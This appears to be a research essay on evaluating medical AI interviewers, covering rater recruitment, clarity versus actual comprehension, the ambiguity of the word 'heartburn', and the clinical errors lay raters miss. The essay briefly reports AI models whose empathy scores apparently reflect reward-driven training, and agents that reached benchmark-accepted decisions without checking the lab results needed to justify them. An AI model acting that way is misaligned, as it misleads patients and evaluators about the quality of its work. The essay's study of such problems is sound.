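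Experience of an illness could bias clarity ratings in either direction. Long-term patients know the vocabulary of their disease, so they may find a question clear that would confuse someone newly diagnosed. They also know which details matter, and may be less patient with vague advice. The evidence suggests that experience has a small effect on empathy ratings. The number of recent visits to a health professional was one of the weakest predictors in the prostate cancer study, and in the video experiments described earlier, cancer survivors and people without cancer saw the doctors similarly. But fewer than 5% of the prostate ratings came from people with ten or more visits in the past year, so the study provides little evidence about people who are seriously ill.

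There is almost no evidence on how raters' first language affects their ratings. Native speakers would probably rate idioms and long sentences as clearer than other patients would. In the jargon study, the four non-native speakers marked fewer terms as unknown than the native speakers did, but four is too few to generalize from. Researchers often design studies to exclude non-native speakers. The NoteAid teams, for example, accepted only crowd workers located in the United States, as a rough check on their English.

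### Pain, fear and familiarity with chatbots

Two raters with the same background may still read a message differently if one is in pain. Calm people tend to mispredict what they would want or do in a state such as pain or fear, which psychologists call the "hot–cold empathy gap." A calm rater will probably overestimate how clear a long question is to someone in pain, who has less attention to give it. The effect on empathy ratings is harder to predict. A calm rater might find a reassuring phrase excessive when a frightened patient would welcome it, or might overlook wording that would alarm the patient.

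The evidence on fear is indirect. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, healthy women who watched a video of a worried doctor remembered less of what the doctor said. Patients worried about a real test result would probably remember even less. This supports the prediction about clarity, but it doesn't show how much a frightened person's ratings would differ from a calm person's.

Raters who use chatbots every day know, for instance, that they can ask for a simpler version of a question, which probably makes them more generous about clarity than newcomers. They may be harsher about empathy because they have read the same sympathetic phrases many times. These are guesses, since the NoteAid and prostate cancer studies didn't record chatbot use, but a developer can test them by adding one question about it to the recruitment form.

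### Asking healthy people to imagine being ill

Telling raters to imagine being the patient is the usual way to make up for these differences. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients*, Sun, Reiter and colleagues (2024) did this with eight people who did not have cancer. Two cancer specialists invented six reports like those a hospital team writes after discussing a patient, and ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4, answered questions about them. The eight raters imagined having bowel or prostate cancer, marked anything that confused them in 23 answers, and scored each answer from 1 to 5.

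On average, the raters gave 3.83 for how well ChatGPT had handled the question, but only 3.33 for whether they would accept the answer from their own doctor. For the four emails that ChatGPT drafted on a doctor's behalf, the scores were 3.75 and 2.75. People seem to be stricter when they imagine receiving an answer than when they judge ChatGPT's performance, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

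Role-play did bring out some needs a patient might have. One participant complained that ChatGPT had explained that the medical team was considering active surveillance (monitoring a cancer without treating it yet), but not why the team thought this was the best approach.

Sun and colleagues also held a workshop for 23 people, including five who had had cancer and one carer. Like the role-players, the patients complained about jargon and generic advice. They added that ChatGPT couldn't tell them what the information meant for them personally, and they worried about data security. Almost all said they would struggle to trust its suggestions without checking them elsewhere, and some patients did not want to be made to use AI. A form about the wording of an answer would never have revealed that they were deciding whether to rely on the system at all.

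The role-players might have raised much the same points if someone had asked them. The workshop groups had an hour of open discussion, and the organisers asked directly whether people would trust the answers. Only the clinicians, not the people who had had cancer, reported that some wording could distress patients. One doctor took a suggestion to "get your affairs in order" to imply that the patient was dying. The groups did not all read the same answers, so this difference may be partly due to chance.

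Neither Sun's team nor Xu's had a comparison group that rated the same material without imagining being the patient, so their results can't show how much that instruction changes ratings. A developer could easily find out by giving the instruction to a random half of the raters. The instruction is worth including in most studies anyway, with enough detail to make the role easier to play. Xu and colleagues, for example, told their raters what disease the patient had and what the doctor might discuss. But a rater who knows what "diuretic" means will still know it while imagining being a patient.

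### What this implies for MAQuE's seven raters

Gong and colleagues don't give the ages, education, first languages or experience of illness of MAQuE's seven raters. The conversations are in English and the team works in Beijing, so readers can't assume the raters were native speakers.

The details Gong and colleagues report about their panel suggest that it would find the questions clearer than many patients would. People with long experience of language models are probably confident readers of text on a screen. Such a panel will tend to mark a tie when only weaker readers would struggle with one model's wording. Gong and colleagues used these ratings to check their automated judge, so the judge would seem accurate even if it overlooked the same wording. A non-native speaker on the panel might have noticed some of these problems, but we can't tell from the published description.

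MAQuE simulates fear in the patient but not in the person judging the conversation. Gong and colleagues give each simulated patient an emotion rated from 1 to 5 in strength, which confrontational questions can raise and reassuring ones can lower. In a test with GPT-4o-Mini as the doctor, its empathy score rose from 0.43 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they added these emotions and memory lapses, while its clarity score stayed at about 0.77. The simulated emotion evidently affected how the doctor model wrote. But the test can't show whether a worried person would have found the questions equally clear, because a language model judged them and the seven human raters were reading about someone else's worry.

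### Recruiting the panel

Suppose a clinic wants an AI to interview people with diabetes before their appointments. The developer should start by using the clinic's records to describe the intended patients' ages, education and first languages, and how long they have had diabetes. The description should cover everyone the clinic will offer the system to, not just early volunteers, who are likely to be the most comfortable with technology.

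The next step is to turn this description into quotas. If the clinic's patients resembled the Massachusetts hospital group, a panel of 40 would need about 21 people aged 55 or over and about 19 with no more than a high school education. Some raters should meet both criteria, because the patients who struggle most may be both older and less educated, and a panel of older graduates and young people who left school early would not represent them. A small panel can't match the patients on everything, so the developer should prioritize the traits most likely to affect the rating. These are probably health literacy and first language when raters judge clarity, and may be age when they judge empathy.

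Screening raters for health literacy requires a test that can tell stronger readers from weaker ones. The standard test in the 2019 NoteAid study couldn't do this for crowd workers, because they all scored in the top band. Asking people how often they need help with medical reading takes seconds, but relies on them knowing when they have misunderstood. The NoteAid teams' own comprehension test takes longer, and is most precise for people of below-average ability, whom screening is meant to bring onto the panel. Platform filters, such as a minimum approval rating, and the later removal of inattentive raters could both keep these people out, so developers have reason to check whom these steps exclude.

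Online platforms may not have enough suitable people. The hospital researchers approached patients in the waiting room, handed them a tablet and gave each participant a $10 gift certificate. Recruiting in a waiting room also brings in people who have the condition. A panel for the diabetes system should include both newly diagnosed and long-standing patients, and the developer should report their ratings separately from those of healthy raters. If the two sets of ratings agree closely, healthy raters may be good enough to judge later versions.

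A team that can't find older or sicker raters might ask a language model to play them. Xu and colleagues tried this with four models, telling each to rate the prostate cancer conversations as a person with a given background would. On average, all four were further from the human ratings than a program that gave every extract the mean score. Those models are now well behind the best, and current ones may do better. But to find out, a developer would need real raters from the missing group, and could then use their ratings instead.

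Finally, a developer's report should state who was left out. The hospital study by Lalor and colleagues is a good model. It reports excluding people who couldn't read English or weren't comfortable with a tablet, and losing 14 participants because the clinic called them to their appointments. The developer should also report how many people declined and which quotas weren't filled. Someone deciding whether to use the system in a clinic for recent immigrants could then see that the ratings don't cover their patients.

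### When the AI is for the general public

A developer might argue that matching raters to patients is unnecessary for a system that anyone can use, because a broad sample of the public already resembles the intended patients. This argument has some merit. In the jargon study, individual workers marked anywhere from 1% to 58% of the terms as unknown, but a statistical model that included age, education, language and health literacy explained only about 7% of the variation. If background matters so little, careful quotas may not be worth the cost.

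But the 7% comes from a panel with very few weak readers or non-native speakers, and a characteristic can't explain much variation when nearly everyone shares it. Lalor and colleagues think their workers probably understood more of the terms than the intended readers would. People who use a medical system also tend to be older than the general public, since illness becomes more common with age.

Even with a representative sample, the average rating can hide a problem. Suppose 64% of the public read well and 36% do not. The good readers give model A 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and the weak readers give it 3.0, while model B gets 4.0 and 3.9. Both models average 3.96, so the developer would see no difference, although model A is much worse for more than a third of users.

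A broad sample is therefore reasonable for a system meant for the public if it includes enough weak readers for the developer to report their ratings separately. A panel as small as MAQuE's can't ensure this, even with random selection. If 36% of the public have low health literacy, about one in five random panels of seven people will include no more than one such person.

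## Testing whether a question is understood as well as whether it looks clear

A clarity rating shows only how clear a question seems to the rater, even if the rater closely resembles the patients. To test whether people understand a medical AI's question, such as "Do you get heartburn?", a developer could also ask lay raters to restate it in their own words, or have people answer it and check whether their answers are true.

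A question can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Doctors use "heartburn" to mean a burning feeling in the chest. Someone who thinks it means a sour taste in the mouth will find a question about heartburn clear, but will restate it wrongly and may answer "yes" without ever having had the burning feeling.

Familiar words cause this problem more than unfamiliar ones do. A rater who has never seen the word "dyspnoea" knows they don't understand it, but a rater who has often heard "heartburn" can have the wrong meaning in mind and still find that the question makes sense.

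### Everyday words with medical meanings

In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) tested 13 phrases on 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair, none of whom had medical or nursing training. For some phrases, participants chose an answer, such as good news or bad news. For others, they wrote what they thought the doctor meant, and two researchers marked these answers independently.

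| Phrase | Intended meaning | Understood correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Your chest X-ray was unremarkable" | Good news | 80% |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| "There were bugs in your urine" | A urinary infection | 29% |
| "The findings on the X-ray were quite impressive" | Usually bad news | 20% |
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
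| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

More people connected "occult infection" with a curse than knew what it meant. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because someone can guess that a phrase is good news but can't easily guess a written definition. Even so, most of the phrases that people often misunderstood contain no word that a lay rater would obviously mark as jargon. A panel of graduates could make these mistakes too. About 65% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly twice the national share, but education made a detectable difference to how well people understood only two of the 13 phrases.

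Gotlieb and colleagues also tested plainer versions of two phrases, and more people understood the plainer version of each. Only 11% understood "You will need to be NPO at 8 am", while 75% understood "You are to have nothing by mouth after 4 pm". Similarly, 87% understood "Your blood culture was negative", while 97% understood a version saying that the blood test showed no infection. But a quarter of people still misunderstood "nothing by mouth", even though it contains only everyday words. The researchers suggest "You should not have anything to eat or drink", which is probably better, though they didn't test it.

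In the Minnesota survey, more confident participants were generally more likely to be right, but confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether someone understands a particular term. In *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, participants accurately explained only 48% of the terms they were confident of knowing. They offered no explanation for another 37%, and when they did explain a term, they were right about three-quarters of the time. In one serious mistake, a participant confidently took "resection margins negative for cancer" to mean that the tumour wasn't cancerous. The phrase means only that there was no cancer at the edges of the tissue the surgeon removed.

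In *The Evaluation of Medical Terms Complexity Using Lexical Features*, Makhmutova, Salton and colleagues (2025) compared how well people said they knew 1,000 medical terms with how well they understood them. Each of 252 people rated their familiarity with 40 of the terms, then chose a definition for each from four options. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, although a fifth of them had medical training. Familiarity ratings helped predict which terms people would get right, but they explained only about a quarter of the variation between terms, by a rough calculation from the published errors. Some of the remaining variation is chance, because only about ten people saw each term.

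The same paper mentions the word "angina", which in English means chest pain from the heart but in many other languages commonly means tonsillitis. A patient who learned English later in life might answer "yes" to "Have you ever had angina?" because of a sore throat, and an AI taking their history would record heart disease.

Recruiting people who have had the illness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Divided by a lack of common language?*, a study of the words that health professionals use about back pain, found that people who were familiar with a term did not always understand it. People who had been treated for back pain knew a few specific terms better, but otherwise misunderstood much the same things as people who had not.

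### What patients mean by "heartburn"

Doctors need to distinguish heartburn from other discomfort in the upper abdomen, known as dyspepsia, because the treatments differ. In *Definitions of reflux disease and its separation from dyspepsia*, Dent describes a study that was meant to exclude anyone whose main symptom was heartburn. Doctors diagnosed dyspepsia in 196 patients after an interview and an endoscopy. Of these, 188 filled in a form that described heartburn without using the word, and 42% of those 188 chose that description as the best match for their main discomfort.

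This doesn't prove that the word misled 42% of the patients. Dent doesn't report how the doctors asked about heartburn, and some patients' symptoms may have changed between the interview and the form. In a survey by Heading, Thomas and colleagues (2016), *Discrepancies between upper GI symptoms described by those who have them*, 67% of people who recorded more than one episode had a different main symptom on different days. But Dent also reports that acid measurements and responses to treatment suggested that many of the 42% did have acid reflux. (AstraZeneca, which makes the reflux drug omeprazole, sponsored the symposium at which Dent spoke.)

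Patients' answers to the plain description also helped predict whether treatment would work. In *The usefulness of a structured questionnaire*, Carlsson, Dent and colleagues (1998) asked patients about "a burning feeling rising from the stomach or lower chest up towards the neck". Those who reported it were more likely to get relief from omeprazole. Among patients diagnosed with dyspepsia, only those who chose it as their main discomfort benefited from the drug. Even with this wording, the whole questionnaire was not a good diagnostic test. It identified 92% of people who had reflux according to endoscopy and acid monitoring, but also flagged 81% of those who didn't.

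Heading and colleagues instead asked people what they called their symptoms. They interviewed 38 people, who described their sensations in their own words, and used those descriptions to write a questionnaire without medical terms. More than 5,000 people in four countries then reported symptoms. Only about 52% of those with a burning sensation in the chest in Britain and the United States called it "heartburn", compared with 29% in Russia and 22% in Brazil. Among Russians with a bitter or acid taste, 57% called that heartburn.

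The Russian and Brazilian participants used words in their own languages, so their answers are weak evidence about the English word. Someone who calls the feeling "indigestion" might still say yes when asked about heartburn, so the British and American figures don't mean that half of patients would answer the AI's question wrongly.

A Chinese study, *Pictograms to Provide a Better Understanding of Gastroesophageal Reflux Symptoms*, had more reassuring results. In it, 28 of 34 laypeople, 53 of 58 physicians and all 45 reflux patients understood the Chinese term for heartburn. But those patients already had a diagnosis, so a doctor had probably explained the term to them. An AI that interviews patients before an appointment will often talk to people who haven't had that explanation.

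Interviews show how people misunderstand terms. In *Patient symptom experience prior to a diagnosis of oesophageal or gastric cancer*, many participants described heartburn as a burning sensation, but one called it a "rotten taste" and another a mild pain on the right of the chest. Some used "heartburn", "reflux" and "indigestion" interchangeably. Replacing "heartburn" with "reflux" wouldn't help much, because *Layperson Perception of Reflux‐Related Symptoms* found that patients were much less likely than clinicians to count symptoms in the chest and throat as reflux.

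### Summaries with similar ratings and different comprehension scores

None of these studies compared how clear people rated several versions of a text with how well people understood each version. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) did so in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 research abstracts that already had a plain-language summary written by a person, and had GPT-4 write six summaries of each. They told GPT-4 to focus on being simple in one summary, informative in another, coherent in a third and faithful to the abstract in a fourth. They gave it all four aims for the fifth summary and none for the sixth.

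The readers were 150 American crowd workers without medical training. Each read a summary and, with the text still on screen, answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results. They then rated from 1 to 5 how easy the summary was to understand and how well organised it was. Next, the summary disappeared and they wrote down what they could remember. Finally, they compared it with the original abstract and rated its content.

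Readers did not find any of the AI versions significantly easier or harder than the human summaries. The GPT-4 summaries that were meant to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity. But readers answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly when a person had written the summary. Guo and colleagues show the size of this difference only in a chart. The memory task showed no significant difference, although they mistakenly say in their discussion that it also favored the human summaries.

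The ratings did not show the difference, even though readers gave them right after the comprehension questions, when they had just had a chance to notice what they didn't understand. This makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on clarity ratings alone.

Another language model, Llama-3, wrote the comprehension questions, and Guo and colleagues don't specify which text it worked from. If it used the human summaries, the questions would have favoured them. The human summaries were also shorter, which may have made the answers easier to find. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the result may not apply to current AI writing. But the gap between ratings and comprehension doesn't depend on AI writing poorly, and could arise with any two texts that read equally smoothly.

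Individual readers who found a summary easier tended to answer more questions correctly, but the link was weak. A rating one standard deviation higher went with accuracy at most 4 percentage points higher. Readers who called themselves experts on the topic did worst. Of these, 21% got all three questions right, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered the topic. They also tended to spend less time on the task, so carelessness may explain part of the gap.

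Readability formulas were even more misleading, since they rated all the AI summaries as easier to read than the human ones. These formulas mostly count the lengths of words and sentences. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *REPQA*, a test of how readable AI health answers are, works like this:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

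"Have you been febrile?" and "Do you get heartburn?" each have four words and five syllables, so both get a reading grade of 0.7, easy enough for a child in the first year of school. But only 9% of the adults surveyed in Minnesota understood the question about being febrile.

### Reading a question and having to answer it

Answering a question takes more work than judging its wording, as the MAQuE example showed. A patient asked "Do you get heartburn?" has to work out what "heartburn" means, remember whether they have felt it, and decide whether having it twice last year counts as "getting" it.

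The later steps can go wrong even when everyone can restate the question. In Loftus's headache interviews, people who heard "frequently" reported about three times as many headaches as people who heard "occasionally". Presumably nearly all of them could have explained either question, so both versions would have passed a paraphrase test, although at least one must have produced inaccurate answers.

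A transcript also hides many of these mistakes. If someone with a burning chest thinks heartburn means a sour taste and answers "No", the reader sees a short question followed by a sensible reply. The reader can notice the mistake only if they know what the patient feels. Conversations like those in MAQuE may not contain such mistakes, because the simulated patient almost certainly knows the medical meaning of "heartburn".

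### Ways to test understanding

The simplest comprehension test is paraphrase. The researcher asks, "How would you put this question to a friend?" and compares the answer with a marking rule written in advance. For heartburn, the rule might require a burning feeling and a location in the chest. Two people should mark the answers separately, as in the Minnesota survey. Paraphrase is biased towards descriptive questions, because people can repeat most of the words without thinking about them. Asking for an example of when someone would answer "yes" makes repetition harder. Written paraphrase can also underestimate the understanding of people who write poorly, so it is better to let them explain the question aloud.

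In a think-aloud interview, people say what they are thinking as they read and answer a question. The interviewer can then ask what they counted as heartburn, or what period they had in mind. This is the best way to find out why a question fails, though speaking aloud may make people think more carefully than they would at home. The aim is to find and fix problems, so the sample can be small if the researcher tests each new version. Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2013) did this with a brief, "gist-based" supplementary leaflet on colorectal cancer screening, testing successive versions on 28 people in total from deprived areas of England.

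To test whether a question produces true answers, the researcher has to know the correct ones. One way is to give lay raters a written case and have them answer as that patient. The case has to describe sensations without naming them, because raters who see the word "heartburn" can answer correctly by matching words. MAQuE's case files could be adapted for this, with people answering the AI's questions in place of the simulated patient. Reading about a burning feeling in the chest is still easier than recognising it in oneself, so the strongest test has people answer about their own health and checks their answers against a careful interview or medical records.

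Multiple-choice questions are quicker to mark but hard to write well. When Makhmutova and colleagues had language models invent false definitions, some were so far from the subject that anyone could rule them out, and the team had to edit the options by hand.

### Official tests for leaflets and drug labels

In Europe, medicine regulators already require patient leaflets to pass a face-to-face test of understanding with members of the public. The official guidance, as quoted in *Making leaflets clearer*, requires 90% of participants to find the requested information and 90% of those to show that they understand it. That is 81% overall, or 16 people out of 20. Researchers who do this kind of user testing also use the problems that readers have to improve the writing and design, according to *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*.

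The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends two kinds of study for drugs sold without a prescription. *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes studies in which people apply a label to somebody else. For example, an interviewer might ask whether John, an invented man with diabetes, could take the drug, and then ask participants to explain their answer, because someone guessing has a 50% chance of being right. *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes studies in which people decide whether they could take the drug themselves. Researchers then check each decision against the person's medical history and, where necessary, laboratory tests or a physical examination.

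| Test | What participants do | Number of people | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| European leaflet test | Find information and show that they understand it | 20 | 16 |
| FDA label comprehension | Apply the label to invented people | Depends on the target | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above a target set in advance |
| FDA self-selection | Apply the label to their own health | Depends on the target | Same rule, for correct decisions |

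The FDA's rule is much stricter than the European test for a small group. If 16 of 20 people understand a leaflet, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A leaflet that only 70% of the public understand would have about a one-in-four chance of reaching 16. With an FDA target of 80%, all 20 people would have to answer correctly, because the lower end of the interval is only 75% with 19 correct answers. The European test is therefore better suited to finding faults during development, while the FDA's approach is better suited to showing that a finished text works.

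The distinction between John's diabetes and one's own is just as relevant to AI questions, though regulators did not write these rules for them. A developer could also follow the FDA's advice to include people with low literacy and to test their reading instead of relying on their education. The FDA warns that good comprehension doesn't predict how people will use a drug.

### An invented example

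Suppose a developer recruits two groups of 20 people. Careful interviews have shown that 10 people in each group get the burning feeling doctors call heartburn. One group sees the question "Do you get heartburn?" and the other sees "Do you get a burning feeling that rises from your stomach or lower chest towards your neck?" The numbers here are made up.

| | "Heartburn" | "Burning feeling…" |
|---|---|---|
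| Call the question clear | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Restate it correctly | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Have the symptom and answer "yes" | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Don't have the symptom and answer "no" | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The 19 clarity ratings are evidence that people like these seldom notice anything wrong with the heartburn question, but not that they understand it. Eight of the 20 restated it wrongly, and at most one of those eight had called it unclear, so at least seven misunderstood the question without realizing it.

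The 12 correct restatements are direct evidence of understanding, but the estimate is not very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of people who understood the question runs from about 36% to 81%. The developer can also use the eight wrong answers to see whether people thought of a sour taste, a stomach ache or a pain near the heart, and reword the question accordingly.

The reworded question did better, with 18 correct restatements. If the two versions were equally easy to understand, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time, so the developer has good reason to prefer the new wording but can't be sure it is better. A developer who relied only on clarity ratings or on the Flesch–Kincaid formula would have kept "heartburn". The formula gives the new version a grade of 7.

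Only the last two rows show whether the answers are true. With the original wording, the AI would record four of the ten people with the symptom as not having it. It is important to report people with and without the symptom separately. If only two people in a group of 20 had heartburn and everybody answered "no", 90% of the answers would be true, but the question would have missed both people who had it.

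### When a clarity rating is enough

A low clarity rating is more informative than a high one. If several lay raters can't follow a question, the developer doesn't need a comprehension test to know it should change. Ratings are therefore a good way to screen out jargon, especially if raters mark any word they couldn't explain. Most people would probably mark "febrile", and the developer could ask "Have you had a fever?" instead.

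Ratings are also enough when the developer only wants to know how a message comes across, such as whether it seems too long or too blunt. They can reveal problems that a comprehension test would miss. In *Patient Recommendations for the Content and Design of Electronic Returns*, one person knew that a negative HIV test was good news but still described a "gut-wrenching reaction" to the word "negative".

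The developer has to decide which of the questions that pass this screening need a comprehension test. The FDA's guidance on labels gives priority to the message "with the greatest clinical consequence to the consumer", and the same principle works for an AI taking a history. A misunderstanding about hobbies will rarely matter, but questions about chest pain, bleeding, pregnancy, allergies and current medicines need testing even if every rater calls them clear, because a wrong answer could change the advice the patient gets.

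## Finding the clinical errors that lay raters miss

A comprehension test can show whether people understand what an AI asks or tells them, but not whether it asked the right questions or said things that were true. Recruiting raters who resemble the patients doesn't help catch these clinical errors, because most patients wouldn't notice them either. Developers therefore need clinicians to look for errors separately, and they need to measure how many the clinicians catch, since trained readers also miss many.

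### Why a mistake can look fine

False statements can be as easy to read as true ones. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on questions about medicines. In two of its worst errors, ChatGPT described tazobactam as a sedative and Actrapid as a painkiller. Tazobactam is part of an antibiotic treatment, and Actrapid is a brand of insulin, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who took it for pain. A lay rater who has heard of neither drug would find both statements clear.

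Good writing may also make readers less suspicious. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for people's tendency to let one good quality raise their ratings of others. A lay rater who finds a reply clear and kind may assume that it is also correct.

Omissions are harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to react to. Someone reading an interview about chest pain sees only the questions the AI asked. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar reason why language models that check medical notes are much worse at spotting omissions than false statements. Doctors may not have this difficulty. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing text with deliberate errors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

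### Inaccurate answers that people understood and trusted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested whether lay readers notice inaccurate answers. The version they posted in 2024, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, describes three experiments with 100 online participants each. The team took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers then picked 30 GPT-3 answers the physicians had graded highly, 30 they had graded poorly and 30 answers written by doctors. Each participant read ten of these without knowing the grades.

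| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the response" (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.56 | 4.32 |
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The understanding scores come from 98 people who also guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time. The other scores come from a different group of 96 people, who acted as analogue patients. Readers found the inaccurate answers as easy to understand as the accurate ones, so their clarity ratings did not show which answers were accurate. Readers were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate advice as the accurate advice. The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance.

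One exchange shows how a fluent but misleading answer can outscore a correct one. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said it wouldn't, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that "It is possible that lung reduction surgery may improve subcutaneous emphysema", and added that there was no guarantee. GPT-3's sentence is shorter and easier to read, and a lay rater can't tell that it suggests the wrong operation. Some of the doctors' answers also contained typing errors and clumsy sentences, which probably lowered their scores.

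The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. An answer with three grades of "maybe" and one of "yes" counted as inaccurate, so some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been roughly right. The four physicians also seem to have known that an AI wrote the answers. Shekar and colleagues had other physicians grade the AI's and the doctors' answers. Physicians who didn't know who wrote them rated the two sets equally accurate, but those who knew gave the AI's answers lower grades. Lay readers were also more likely to call an AI answer valid when it was accurate (95%) than when it was inaccurate (87%).

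GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models make fewer mistakes. But they also write better, so there is little reason to expect lay readers to spot the remaining mistakes more easily.

### When the mistake is blatant

Lay readers do better when the advice is obviously careless. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the chatbot's replies were inaccurate. Between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that each of these was accurate, compared with 62% to 87% for the accurate replies. Participants also trusted the inaccurate replies about two points less on a seven-point scale.

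Denecke and Gabarron's participants probably did better than Shekar's because an AI tool had written these mistakes on request. One reply told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", and 77% of participants rejected it. The wrong answer that misled the most participants was a more ordinary one, which attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration; 36% thought it accurate. For the inaccurate chest-pain reply, 27% agreed that it was accurate and another 31% were neutral, so fewer than half rejected advice that could have been fatal.

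Tone made little difference. On the seven-point scale, participants rated how confident the accurate replies sounded at an average of 5.4 when the wording was confident and 5.3 when it was tentative. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Developers therefore can't count on cautious wording to make readers look harder for mistakes.

These results are exploratory. Denecke and Gabarron judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and tone, accuracy and disclaimers did not vary independently.

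The participants also wrote comments, which the researchers sorted into themes using two language models. One theme was that the chatbot should have asked follow-up questions. Lay readers can evidently notice when an AI gives advice without asking anything, but it is much harder to notice one missing question when the AI has asked many sensible ones.

### Omissions when the AI asks the questions

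A clinician can check each statement in an AI's advice, but when an AI takes a history, the biggest danger is usually what it doesn't ask. Patients may not mention a symptom that they don't know is important, and the doctor who later reads the transcript then sees a consistent story and has no reason to suspect that a symptom is missing.

Recent models still often fail to ask relevant follow-up questions when drafting replies to patients' messages, according to C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, a news summary of a study. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the study also found errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts. The researchers analysed 146,000 messages and tested drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and smaller models.

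The MAQuE benchmark measures omissions more directly, by counting the facts in the patient's case file that the AI's questions bring out. The table gives Gong and colleagues' results for six of the models they tested in 2025.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Facts brought out | Questions asked | Clarity (0–1) | Empathy (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 37.4% | 9.6 | 0.792 | 0.522 |
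| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.2% | 28.8% | 6.7 | 0.836 | 0.669 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 66.2% | 38.5% | 9.7 | 0.785 | 0.774 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 57.8% | 33.8% | 9.9 | 0.624 | 0.434 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5% | 22.6% | 5.1 | 0.751 | 0.544 |
| UltraMedical | 54.0% | 22.5% | 10.0 | 0.590 | 0.877 |

UltraMedical had the highest empathy score and the second-lowest accuracy. GPT-5 made every diagnosis, and it was right 40.4% of the time when given only the patient's main complaint and 85.2% when given the whole case file. UltraMedical's ten questions closed less than a third of that gap, compared with nearly two-thirds for GPT-4o's. Gong and colleagues think UltraMedical's empathy score probably reflects how its developers rewarded it in training.

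Averaging clarity and empathy into a single score for patient experience would rank UltraMedical third of all the models, at 0.73, well above GPT-4o at 0.66. But GPT-4o's questions led to more correct diagnoses than any other model's.

Clarity was a better guide to correct diagnosis than empathy. Across the models, its correlation with correct diagnoses was about 0.66, compared with about −0.27 for empathy, though neither figure is precise with so few models. Clarity can still mislead in a particular case. Gemini asked the clearest questions but brought out fewer facts than Baichuan, whose questions were among the least clear. Gemini and DeepSeek were among the four clearest models and also asked the fewest questions, and a short interview may be easy to follow partly because it leaves things out.

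MAQuE's automated judge scored clarity and empathy and also determined which facts had been revealed. Only the diagnoses had a fixed right answer. However, the seven lay raters also compared UltraMedical with other models. Their judgments of empathy closely matched the automated judge's, and they probably found UltraMedical the warmest too.

No model brought out more than 38.5% of the facts, but this share is not a safety score. The simulated patient can reveal only about 30 facts in a whole interview, and the cases from licensing exams, which make up nearly half the benchmark, average 36 facts each, so even perfect questioning couldn't bring out everything.

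The benchmark also counts every fact equally. In one case, a 65-year-old farmer has a dry, painful lip. The file lists 11 facts, including that he has had several skin cancers and that he has tried Vaseline. An AI gets the same credit for finding out about the Vaseline as about the cancers.

A correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the AI asked the questions it should have. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found a similar problem among AI agents that look up test results and place medical orders. In nine of 587 runs that a benchmark had accepted, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would have justified the decision. The same shortcut could have harmed another patient.

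### More training does not always find more errors

A study by Krichevsky and colleagues suggests that finding errors takes more than having the most highly trained person available look for them. The study used 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. Three doctors compared ChatGPT's answers with those from the centre's own physicians and noted whether each answer contained a factual error.

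| Evaluator | Experience | Found errors in ChatGPT's answers | Found errors in physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" | 1 year, internal medicine and toxicology | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| "Advanced" | 4 years, internal medicine | 32.9% | 7.1% |
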